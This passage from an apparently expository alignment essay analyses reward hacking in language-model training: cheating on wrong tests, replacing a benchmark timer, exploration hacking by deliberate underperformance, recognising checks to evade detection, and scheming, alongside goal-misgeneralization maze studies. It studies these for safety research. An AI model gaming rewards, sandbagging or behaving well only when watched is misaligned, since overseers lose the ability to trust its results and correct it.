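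A model is less likely to find an exploit that is well hidden. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the AI must write a program that runs faster than a reference program. A model can cheat by slowing the reference down. Models that could read the checking code found this hack twice, while models that couldn't read it never found the hack in 49 attempts.

The third difference is whether a cue marks the episodes where reward and intent diverge. A test that contradicts its specification is one such cue, and a model could learn a narrow rule that applies only when it sees one. A steady gap between reward and intent has no cue, so any behaviour that exploits it has to operate everywhere. That behaviour need not be reward-seeking. If raters slightly prefer confident answers, a habit of sounding confident will earn the extra hundredth of reward on every task without the model thinking about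 raters. Rare flaws can also lack a cue, since a lenient test may look just like a thorough one.

In real training, conflicts between reward and the intended goal can be rare overall but present in every episode of one kind of task. All the tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, share one program that times the results. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model can replace the timer with one that always returns zero, which makes any program appear infinitely fast. If such tasks made up 1% of training, conflicts would be rare overall, but the model would have a clear cue for when they occur and plenty of practice with them.

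### Can a model avoid the episodes that would change it?

In Turner's example of steering clear, an agent has learned to want raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and the algorithm will never have an episode of eating a blueberry to learn from. People avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

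This might protect a motive from rare, large gaps between reward and the intended goal, but it can't work when there is a gap in every episode. A model that never special-cases 1900 gives training no cheating to reinforce, even without foresight. Foresight would matter for a model that sometimes cheats, because a single cheating attempt among eight honest ones is enough for training to start reinforcing cheating.

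One critic objected that an agent able to predict its own retraining could also predict the reward, and so would choose the blueberry. That follows only if the agent cares about reward. A harder problem is that an agent whose goal is raspberries might eat the blueberry anyway, hoping that a high score will leave its goals intact. Whether this works depends on whether the update strengthens a taste for blueberries or the whole plan of eating blueberries now to get raspberries later. Nobody can yet say in general which it would strengthen.

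Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether models can resist training by avoiding high-scoring responses. They first taught models to underperform deliberately on certain kinds of task, then used reinforcement learning to reward good performance on them. The models kept avoiding the high-scoring responses and resisted the training, while still doing well on related tasks. However, monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could detect the avoidance, and training the models to imitate good answers quickly restored their performance.

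The experiment shows that avoidance can work once a model has the habit, but the researchers had trained the habit into the model, and it protected a strategy of underperforming rather than an intended motive. Jang and colleagues also examined leading models without this special training. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, especially if they came across it while working, but they were weaker at acting on that reasoning. A developer shouldn't count on a model to protect its good motives this way, and a model that could might also protect bad ones.

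### What developers' checks select for

Developers' checks can turn behaviour that earns reward in training into evidence against the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the term "double bind" for the position this puts unintended motives in. Besides testing the model before release, developers might set traps for it, read its reasoning or monitor its everyday use.

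Checks of this kind are better at catching rare, blatant cheating than a small, steady bias. If a model cheats openly in one episode in a hundred and developers carefully read 500 comparable transcripts, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case. An average gain of 0.01 reward per episode is not worth that risk of detection. If a model instead gets the same average gain by making every answer slightly more flattering, no single transcript would alarm a reader.

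A model can also avoid being caught by recognising when it is being checked. Suppose it cheats just as often when it thinks nobody is checking, but recognises nine checks in ten and behaves well in those. Only about 50 of the 500 transcripts could then show cheating, and the chance of catching it falls to about 40%. Mallen and Shlegeris expect models that want to be deployed, including schemers, to fail inspection less often than strict reward-seekers, because failing would work against that goal. Such models might still fail if they can't reliably tell a test from real use.

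If a model fails a check and developers keep adjusting its training until it passes, they may teach it to behave well in tests or to recognise them, without changing what it does elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Repairing the tasks avoids that problem, because it removes the reward for cheating whether or not the model hides. Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs, using one model to look for hacks, a second to patch the check, and a third to confirm that an honest solution still passes. This cut a stronger attacker's success rate from 76% to zero on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on a set of terminal tasks. The third model's step is important, because tests written to block hacks can also block honest work. When Rajan had a model write extra tests against known hacks, 62% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct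 fix. A developer who adds such a test without checking it turns a lenient task into one like the leap-year example, where honest work gets no reward.

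## Can a rare conflict be absorbed without a change of motive?

A model that earns a point by special-casing 1900 may have learned any of several things, some of which would not change its behaviour on sound tasks.

### Four ways to earn the same point

The smallest change is a memorized exception. The model learns to associate this one task, perhaps through the wording of its specification, with a function that returns "true" for 1900. It writes honest code for every other task, including those with wrong tests.

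A narrow rule, such as matching the test whenever it contradicts the specification, covers a whole kind of situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives another example, a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped but never reasons about how its work is scored.

The model could also revise a belief, as Mallen and Shlegeris suggest, and treat the tests as the better guide to what the developers want. It could do this without being shown its score as evidence, because training reinforces parameter changes that raise reward, and deferring to the tests would raise it.

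Alternatively, the motive itself could change. The model would then special-case 1900 because it expects a high score, and the same expectation would guide its work on the ninety-nine sound tasks, where it would produce the same code as before.

All four models earn the point on the leap-year task, so distinguishing them requires other tasks. For example, the model might later have to write a fast program and find that it can replace the timer that measures speed, or the developers might tell it that they don't want it to exploit flaws in tests.

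| What the model learned | Another wrong test | A timer it can replace | Told that exploits are unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized exception | Honest code | Honest code | May still special-case 1900 out of habit |
| Narrow rule | Matches the test | Honest code | May still match wrong tests out of habit |
| Revised belief | Matches the test | Depends on how broad the belief is | Stops, if it believes the developers |
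| Reward-seeking | Matches the test | Replaces the timer, if it expects a higher score | Stops only where it expects exploits to lose reward |

Believing that test writers have the final say on how a function should behave would not affect how a model treats timers. But a model that believed the developers want the highest score by any means would behave almost like a reward-seeker, except that evidence about what the developers want could change its behaviour.

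The last column is hard to use as a test. A reward-seeker may stop because it takes the instruction as a sign of what the grader will check. A model with a revised belief may carry on because it doubts the instruction, and Højmark and colleagues note that models can be suspicious of claims that developers put in their prompts. Retraining is similarly ambiguous, because a reward-seeker penalised for special-casing may only learn that special-casing no longer earns reward.

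Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by making the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They fine-tune two copies of a model on made-up papers, news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents imply that the grader rewards one style of Python code and the company's leadership prefers another. For the other copy, the documents swap the two styles. A model that only tries to find out what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader.

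Across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate example, a model late in training answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. A mistaken belief about what the user wanted can hardly explain that answer. Belief revision is therefore an incomplete explanation for heavily trained models, but these results don't show how many conflicts the change took.

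### Rarity slows a rule as much as a motive

When a conflict occurs in only one episode in a hundred, its rarity is no reason to expect the model to learn a rule about wrong tests rather than a new motive, because it would have to learn either one from the same episodes. On a sound task, no test contradicts the specification, so the rule never applies and training can't strengthen it.

If log-odds rise in proportion to the advantage, the two spread at these rates:

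$$\left(\frac{d\ell}{dt}\right)_{\text{rule}}=\eta dg \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{d\ell}{dt}\right)_{\text{motive}}=\eta\big[dg-(1-d)c\big]$$

As before, $c$ is the reward that reward-seeking loses in an average ordinary episode. If $c$ is zero and both start out equally common, they spread equally fast, however rare the conflicts are.

If the reward-seeking motive lowers reward on ordinary episodes, it no longer ties with the rule, which has no such effect. When the loss is above the break-even level, about a hundredth of a point per ordinary episode for $d=0.01$ and $g=1$, only the rule can spread.

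The starting propensities matter because a matching habit and reward-seeking earn the same point on wrong tests. Once the model reliably matches wrong tests for any reason, a reward-seeking attempt earns no more than the model's usual attempt, so training stops reinforcing reward-seeking. Suppose that on wrong tests the model follows a matching habit in one attempt in 100, seeks reward in one in 1,000, and otherwise writes honest code. Under plain gradient ascent, by the time the model matches 99% of wrong tests, the habit produces about 850 attempts for every one that comes from reward-seeking. The replicator-style rule keeps the ratio at ten to one, so reward-seeking would produce one cheating attempt in eleven.

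Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI alignment research group, calls the first pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In its simulations, when two equally rewarded options start out equally likely, different runs end with different winners by chance, especially if each update uses few attempts and takes a large step.

In a model that has only been trained to predict text, the habit of copying expected values probably has an early advantage over reward-seeking, because the model only has to read the test to copy a value, whereas reward-seeking requires some idea of a grader. This advantage may shrink as reinforcement learning goes on. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader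 without seeking reward, but training could develop that awareness into reward-seeking.

Training can favour a reward-seeking motive over narrow rules if what is learned on one task changes behaviour on others. If the broken tasks were split evenly among ten unrelated kinds, a rule specific to one kind would be reinforced by a tenth of the updates, while a motive that transferred fully would be reinforced by all of them. How well the motive transfers is an open question.

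According to *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking beats the local habit in a single environment only if it earns more from the start or improves faster. Neither seems likely when the model can read the wrong test, because copying the expected value from it already earns the full point. Reasoning about the grader is more useful when the tests are hidden and the model has to work out what they check.

### The case for rules and the case for a general motive

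A rule about wrong tests is quick to apply and has no effect on tasks whose tests are correct. Carlsmith argues more broadly that such rules of thumb often beat explicit reasoning when a mind has to perform quickly in a limited range of environments. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would fail in another market.

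Carlsmith also doubts that changing a goal always leaves skill unaffected. In Carlsmith's example, an animal-rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, while a colleague enjoys the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects what people notice and how they act. Carlsmith uses this example to question whether schemers would perform as well as other models, but it also applies to reward-seekers. A model that writes good code only for the score might write slightly worse code than one that cares about the code, and even a slight difference matters when only one case in a hundred involves a conflict. However, many people do excellent work purely for the money, and AI systems may separate goals from skills more cleanly than people do.

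Mallen and Shlegeris give the main argument on the other side. A collection of local habits does badly in a new environment, where the model has no habit yet but may already be able to predict what would score well. Each time training introduces such an environment, it strengthens the general motive to score well. They compare this to language models learning from text. Training on a passage strengthens both the exact next words and the general patterns that predict them, but the general patterns get more updates overall because they apply to more passages. They add that a single general motive might take up fewer parameters than many separate ones.

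The comparison with text is weaker when conflicts are rare. Grammar helps to predict nearly every sentence, but reward-seeking does better than the intended motive only on broken tasks. On the other ninety-nine tasks in every hundred, doing the task properly may well be the general pattern that gets the most reinforcement. The argument from new environments holds up better, but it works only if new kinds of flaw keep appearing and the model sees how to exploit them before it has learned a rule for them.

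Mallen and Shlegeris concede that this may not happen. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, such as one fixed reward model plus test cases, a model with one drive for each kind could earn all the available reward. The leap-year example has one reward function and one kind of flaw, so a single rule is enough.

### Mixtures of motives

A model can also combine motives, which makes it harder to tell a rule from a change of motive. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish a drive that is always present but rarely affects behaviour from one that is present only in certain contexts. A model might always have a drive to make tests pass, which changes nothing on sound tasks because honest code passes them anyway. Or it might have that drive only when a prompt looks like a training exercise. Both models match the wrong test for 1900. But if a user asks them to write both a program and its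 tests, the model that always has the drive might write tests that are too easy. An apparently narrow rule in training may therefore be a general drive that rarely affected behaviour there.

Whether a model develops separate drives may depend on how different its training situations are. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* predicts separate specialists, with a thin layer that switches between them, when a model can easily tell its training regimes apart and they have little in common. When the regimes have much in common, it predicts one mechanism that works everywhere. A contradictory test is easy to recognise, which favours a separate rule. But the programming around it is the same as on any sound task, which favours a single mechanism, and a disposition to satisfy the tests would cover both cases.

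Geodesic describes a model's motives as a set of weights on several drives, each reinforced to the extent that it contributed to a rewarded action. For example, a model might write a sound program partly to meet the user's needs and partly to get a high score. On this view, motives change through gradual shifts in the weights, which developers could easily miss. Geodesic simulated three runs that began with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking, both equally good at the training task. The runs had indistinguishable success rates in training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned way of thinking turned out well on new tasks.

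### What networks do with rare examples

Researchers have studied rare exceptions for longer in supervised learning, where training supplies the right answer for every example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition that can be turned into an experiment. For a training set $S$ and an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it compares a model $h$ trained on the whole set with one trained without that example:

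$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\,\sim\, A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{h\,\sim\, A(S\setminus i)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $A$ is the learning algorithm. A large difference, say above 0.5, means that the model memorized the label. To apply this to the coding model, one would train it twice, once with the leap-year task and once without it. If the model special-cases 1900 only after training with the task, it memorized an exception. If it does so after both runs, the other tasks must have taught it something more general.

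Feldman's main result is that good learners often have to memorize. Real data have a long tail of rare types, such as an unusual bird seen from an odd angle. A learner can't tell from a single example whether its type will appear again, but there are so many rare types that ignoring them all hurts accuracy. In one calculated case, with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the training examples are the only one of their type. A learner that fails to fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

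A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that such results may not carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine what they memorized with other features to handle new cases. A memorized exception may therefore affect more than the training example it came from.

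Feldman's theory explains why a model would store exceptions, but not whether they change its behaviour on other examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large networks on three tasks where a shortcut works for most examples and fails for a few. In Waterbirds, the network sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and the background usually indicates which type the bird is. In CelebA, it identifies hair colour, and gender is a shortcut because few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, it judges how two sentences are related, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

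| Task | Smallest group's share of training data | Worst group, training accuracy | All groups, test accuracy | Worst group, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The networks got nearly every rare training example right but still did badly on new examples of the same kind. They kept using the shortcut even though about 1% of the training data were exceptions to it.

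A follow-up paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), explains why. The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally, and varied the size of the network. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new examples in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. The paper's explanation is that large networks tend towards solutions that need as little memorization as possible. Relying on the background means memorizing only the birds on unusual backgrounds, while relying on the bird means memorizing every picture in which the bird is hard to make out.

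In the coding example, the intended motive corresponds to the background because it earns the reward on most tasks, and reward-seeking corresponds to the bird because it earns the reward on all of them. The failure that makes a bird classifier poor would be desirable here, because the model would keep the intended motive and memorize the exceptions.

But the intended motive's advantage depends on how accurately a reward-seeker judges its grader. If 100 of 10,000 tasks are broken, the intended motive needs 100 memorized exceptions. A reward-seeker that misjudges its grader on 2% of tasks needs 200 corrections, so the intended motive requires less memorization. If it never misjudges its grader, it needs no corrections, and the same tendency to favour less memorization would favour reward-seeking. The two require equal memorization when the reward-seeker misjudges its grader on 1% of tasks,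 which is close to the break-even value of 0.0101 calculated earlier.

When the same researchers discarded most of the common examples and kept all the rarest ones, a large network's worst-group error on CelebA fell to 15.1%, although it now trained on only 3.4% of the data. This raised the share of blond men, the rarest group, without changing their number. If motives followed the same pattern, a hundred conflicts among 400 tasks would be more likely to change a motive than a hundred among 10,000. By the earlier arithmetic, the two would exert the same total push if there were no penalty on ordinary episodes. Applying a result about image classifiers to motives is a large extrapolation, so this is a hypothesis to test on language models.

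There is also some evidence about where networks store exceptions. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three channels in a Waterbirds network. Channels are small parts of the network that each respond to a particular visual pattern. Accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on the rare training groups and by at most about 2 on the common ones. This fits the idea that a network can learn an exception without changing how it handles other cases, although this network classified only 48% and 70% of its two rare groups correctly before any channels were switched off.

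Memorization is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a label supplies the right answer each time the task appears. A reward can reinforce a special case only after the model has tried it. Suppose training returns to the leap-year task ten times, with eight attempts each time. If the model special-cases 1900 in one attempt in 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once in those 80 attempts is about 8%.

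Memorization also requires repetition, because remembering the answer to one task raises later reward only if that task appears again. Some developers do train on a fixed set of tasks many times over. If they generate fresh tasks instead, the leap-year task never returns, and only something that carries over to other tasks can raise later reward, whether it is a rule, a belief or a motive. Fresh tasks therefore rule out memorizing single answers, which is the most harmless way to absorb a conflict.

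### The nearest goal that earns full reward

In the leap-year example, a model with the intended motive falls only slightly short of full reward, and several small changes would close the gap. Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* discusses where training would move such a model. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the training procedure that adjusts the parameters in small steps.

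Carlsmith calls this worry the "nearest max-reward goal" story. It assumes that by the time a model understands its own training, it will have a goal that earns slightly less than full reward. Training then makes whatever change most easily gains the remaining reward. "Nearest" means easiest for training to reach, roughly in the direction where reward rises most steeply. Carlsmith asks whether the nearest max-reward goal would make the model a schemer.

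One reason to think so is that a great many goals lead to scheming, since long-term power helps with almost any ambitious aim. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. (Not if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, as Carlsmith notes. Schemers' goals may be clustered like that, because they all require the model to care about what happens after the episode.)

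One reply is that training changes a model in small steps that each have to raise the reward, and caring slightly more about the future may not raise it. Another is that earlier training has already brought the model close to the goal developers specified. For example, a model that wants round gold objects needs only a small change to want gold coins. A third is that if the model's motives are a tangle of habits and impulses, redirecting them all towards long-term power would take much more work than adjusting one part. Carlsmith finds these replies substantial but not decisive, and is left with some additional worry about schemers. In the full report, Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming by any route at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained with the standard methods of 2023 on long, varied tasks.

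In the leap-year case, learning a rule about wrong tests requires a smaller change to the model than learning to scheme. Each small increase in the chance of matching a wrong test earns slightly more reward, and nothing else about the model has to change. Reward-seeking can also develop gradually, provided the model sometimes reasons about its score. How much the model must change to become reward-seeking depends on its existing motives. Carlsmith points out that training on human ratings may leave a model motivated by something like human approval, which is close to a grader's judgement. A model that learned to be helpful by seeking approval would therefore need to change less than one motivated to write working code.

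A model may also learn the nearest goal first and then leave it with more training. Geodesic simulated a model that could solve 80% of its tasks honestly or earn full reward on all of them with a hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the model first learned the honest approach, but further training moved it to the hack because the honest approach still missed a fifth of the reward. A model that has learned a rule for every flaw in its training tasks already earns full reward, so further training leaves it as it is until the developers add a kind of flaw that its rules don't cover.

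## What do game-playing agents learn when two goals rarely conflict?

Nobody knows exactly what share of a language model's training tasks reward the wrong thing, but a researcher can set that share in a small computer game. Because a program generates the levels, the researcher can make two goals agree in 98% of them and conflict in the other 2%, train an agent on the mixture, and then test it on new levels where the goals always conflict. The agents usually start as untrained networks, so they have no earlier goals and know nothing about how training works.

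Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. During training, the researchers always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before. When the researchers let the agents pass through the wall at the end, they kept running in all 114 cases where they reached it, which suggests that they had learned to run right.

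The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares improved it further. They tried no smaller share above zero, so even fewer conflicts might be enough in this game.

A maze experiment in the same paper was less encouraging. The agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay in the upper right corner during training. As in CoinRun, the agents learned the location and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. Going to the corner was now an imperfect strategy, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. These conflicts were common but mild, since an agent that headed for the corner still ended up near the cheese. The severity of each conflict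 therefore matters as well as the number of conflicts, which is consistent with the product $dg$ in the earlier arithmetic.

### When can the wrong goal survive?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition under which conflicts between two goals are too rare to prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. The paper compares a true goal, which training rewards, with a proxy goal, which usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the true goal by more than $C$, where the return is the total reward from an episode, with later rewards counting for less. For example, suppose the true goal is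 to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, an agent can go to the corner and stay there until time runs out, without reaching the cheese.

Let $d$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, since it plays the same role as the divergence rate, and let $\beta$ be the larger share that the agent meets afterwards. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The paper's first theorem is that if $d\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and satisfies both of these conditions:

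$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi)\;\ge\; V^{*}_{\text{train}}-\varepsilon \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}}(\pi)\;<\;V^{*}_{\text{later}}-\beta C$$

Here $V$ is the policy's average return under the true goal and $V^{*}$ is the best possible average.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $d$, which is within the tolerance. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best return, a policy that always goes to the corner is within the tolerance. If every later level is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, the same policy loses more than half a point per level.

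The theorem proves that goal misgeneralization is possible but does not predict how often it happens. A policy that always goes to the cheese is also within the tolerance, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which acceptable policies training tends to find. Setting $d$ above $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee the right goal either. If the proxy policy loses only a tenth of a point in each conflict, it stays within the tolerance until $d$ reaches ten times $\varepsilon$. The tolerance is a formal version of what Carlsmith calls slack, and few developers could quantify it for a real training run.

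### Thresholds in three mazes

To find out what training does in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the rare levels where they are apart, touching the dish ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so going out of the way for spare keys wastes time.

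The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 (one in 100,000) to 0.1, and also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the mixture, agents learned the rewarded goal only when the share of distinguishing levels was above a certain threshold. The table includes CoinRun for comparison.

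| Game | Rewarded goal | Goal that usually agrees with it | Share of conflicts at which agents learned the rewarded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right-hand end | 2% or less |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

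Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they navigated competently, but went to the corner or the dish instead of pursuing the intended goal.

Agents can meet a rare conflict many times during training. The agents in Cheese in the Corner trained for 200 million steps in episodes of at most 128 steps, so each agent went through at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, the cheese was away from the corner in roughly 15,000 of those episodes, and the agents still learned to go to the corner. Training for longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish. Memorizing individual levels would not have helped the agents, because the program kept generating new ones.

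### Why the thresholds differ

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish depends partly on how the researchers represented the game to the agent, so no single percentage can separate safe mixtures from unsafe ones. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, which made the dish more prominent. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when conflicts were very rare. Adding dish grids made agents much more likely to pursue the dish at the same share of conflicts.

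It is also hard to predict which features will most influence a network. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

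Brown and Young also studied how an agent's earlier goals affect its later ones. They trained 96 agents on one object and then on another, and tested them on pairs of objects. The agents kept valuing features of the first object even when those features were no longer related to the reward. If the second object shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

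In their mathematical model of these effects, each feature has a value, and training raises the total value of the rewarded object's features to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If training then switches to a red cross, red already supplies 2, so red and cross split the remaining 2 and cross ends up with a value of 1. If the first object had been a blue diamond instead, cross would have ended up with 2. In both cases diamond keeps its value of 2, because nothing in the second stage penalises pursuing diamonds.

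By analogy, a model that already has the goal of writing correct code might learn little from the extra reward for passing tests, because pursuing that goal is enough to earn the reward on most tasks. But agents in these mazes never lost reward by valuing red, so the experiment doesn't show how many conflicts it would take to overcome the effect. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, although the large number of combinations partly makes up for that.

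A third influence is simplicity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. They measured how far a policy falls short of the best possible return, which they call its regret, and how complex it is, meaning roughly how finely its parameters have to be tuned. For an idealised learner that updates on evidence as a Bayesian would, they show that a simple policy with higher regret can be preferred until the learner has seen about $n^{*}$ episodes:

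$$\frac{n^{*}}{\ln n^{*}}=\frac{\text{extra complexity of the better policy}}{\text{regret it saves per episode}}$$

An agent that goes to the corner incurs no regret when the cheese is there, so going to the cheese instead reduces average regret in proportion to the share of episodes where the cheese is elsewhere. If going to the cheese adds 200 in complexity and reduces regret by 0.1 per episode, the switch from corner to cheese comes after about 20,000 episodes. If conflicts are ten times rarer, the reduction is 0.01 per episode and the switch comes after about 250,000.

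Real agents also moved from simple policies to complex ones. When the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes, agents typically began by moving up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later they headed for the top left and passed through the cheese if it lay on the way. They went straight to the cheese only in a third stage. The average complexity estimates for the stages were 28, 126 and 329. So even when the goals conflicted often, agents did not learn the rewarded goal immediately. However, Elliott and colleagues tracked these stages only when the cheese was randomly placed in between 40% and 70% of episodes, and it is an open question how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner.

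### Making rare conflicts common

An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A training process that selects high-regret levels will therefore find the levels where the two goals conflict, even if nobody has labelled them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case, where an adversary can choose any mixture of levels to maximise the agent's regret. If training brings the agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest regret achievable against this adversary, the agent's return after training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however rare the conflicts were initially.

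They tested two practical approximations. One samples levels from the original mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 with the highest regret for training. The other also makes edited copies of stored levels. The edits move walls or the mouse's starting place but leave the cheese where it is, so this method can make many rare levels from one.

Both methods require the best possible return on each level. One estimate, which takes little compute, is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum with an algorithm that solves each maze.

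In Cheese in the Corner, agents learned the rewarded goal under every combination of method and estimate when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest combination, editing with the true maximum, worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, a run in one of the cheese games draws only about 16 distinguishing levels from the original mixture, and the method works by selecting and copying them. With no distinguishing levels, these methods had nothing to copy and failed, unless the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese.

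Estimating regret from the agent's best return so far failed in Keys and Chests. The levels that distinguish the two goals have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. Its best return is then well below the true maximum, which makes the level's estimated regret small. The editing method therefore chose the wrong levels and did worse than ordinary random sampling.

Selecting levels for regret rather than low scores matters. When the researchers instead selected the levels with the lowest returns in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels usually had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

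### When the reward itself is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that distinguish the two goals, but they acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual cases. If it is, selecting levels by regret will amplify the error.

Suppose a developer chooses coding tasks by their estimated regret, which is the best reward so far minus the average reward. If one of eight attempts at the broken leap-year task special-cases 1900, the estimated regret is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. A sound task that the model solves in six of eight attempts has an estimated regret of 1/4. If 1% of tasks are broken and the developer samples tasks in proportion to their estimated regret, broken tasks make up 3.4% of training. Once the model solves sound tasks in 95% of attempts, that share rises to 15%, provided that the model still special-cases 1900 one time in eight.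 The methods in the maze experiments keep only the highest-regret levels, so they could concentrate training on broken tasks even more.

A simpler filter has a similar effect. To save computing time, a developer might drop tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward, since they give no training signal. As the model improves, the filter removes more of the sound tasks but keeps any broken task that the model exploits only some of the time.

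Better estimates of regret would make the problem worse. If the model has never special-cased 1900, its best reward on the task is 0, so an estimate of regret based on that reward is also 0, and the developer's process ignores the task. An estimate based on the highest possible score would put the regret at 1 for as long as the model stayed honest, so the process would keep returning to the task. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related limit of these methods. Once the agent's regret is as low as the method can guarantee on every level, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. A model that steadily refused to exploit broken tests might similarly end up training on little besides broken tests.

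Given the maze result for one level in 100,000, a handful of flawed tasks among a million could also have a large and unwelcome influence if the training process seeks out tasks where the model could score higher and then produces variations on them.

### From cheese to reward

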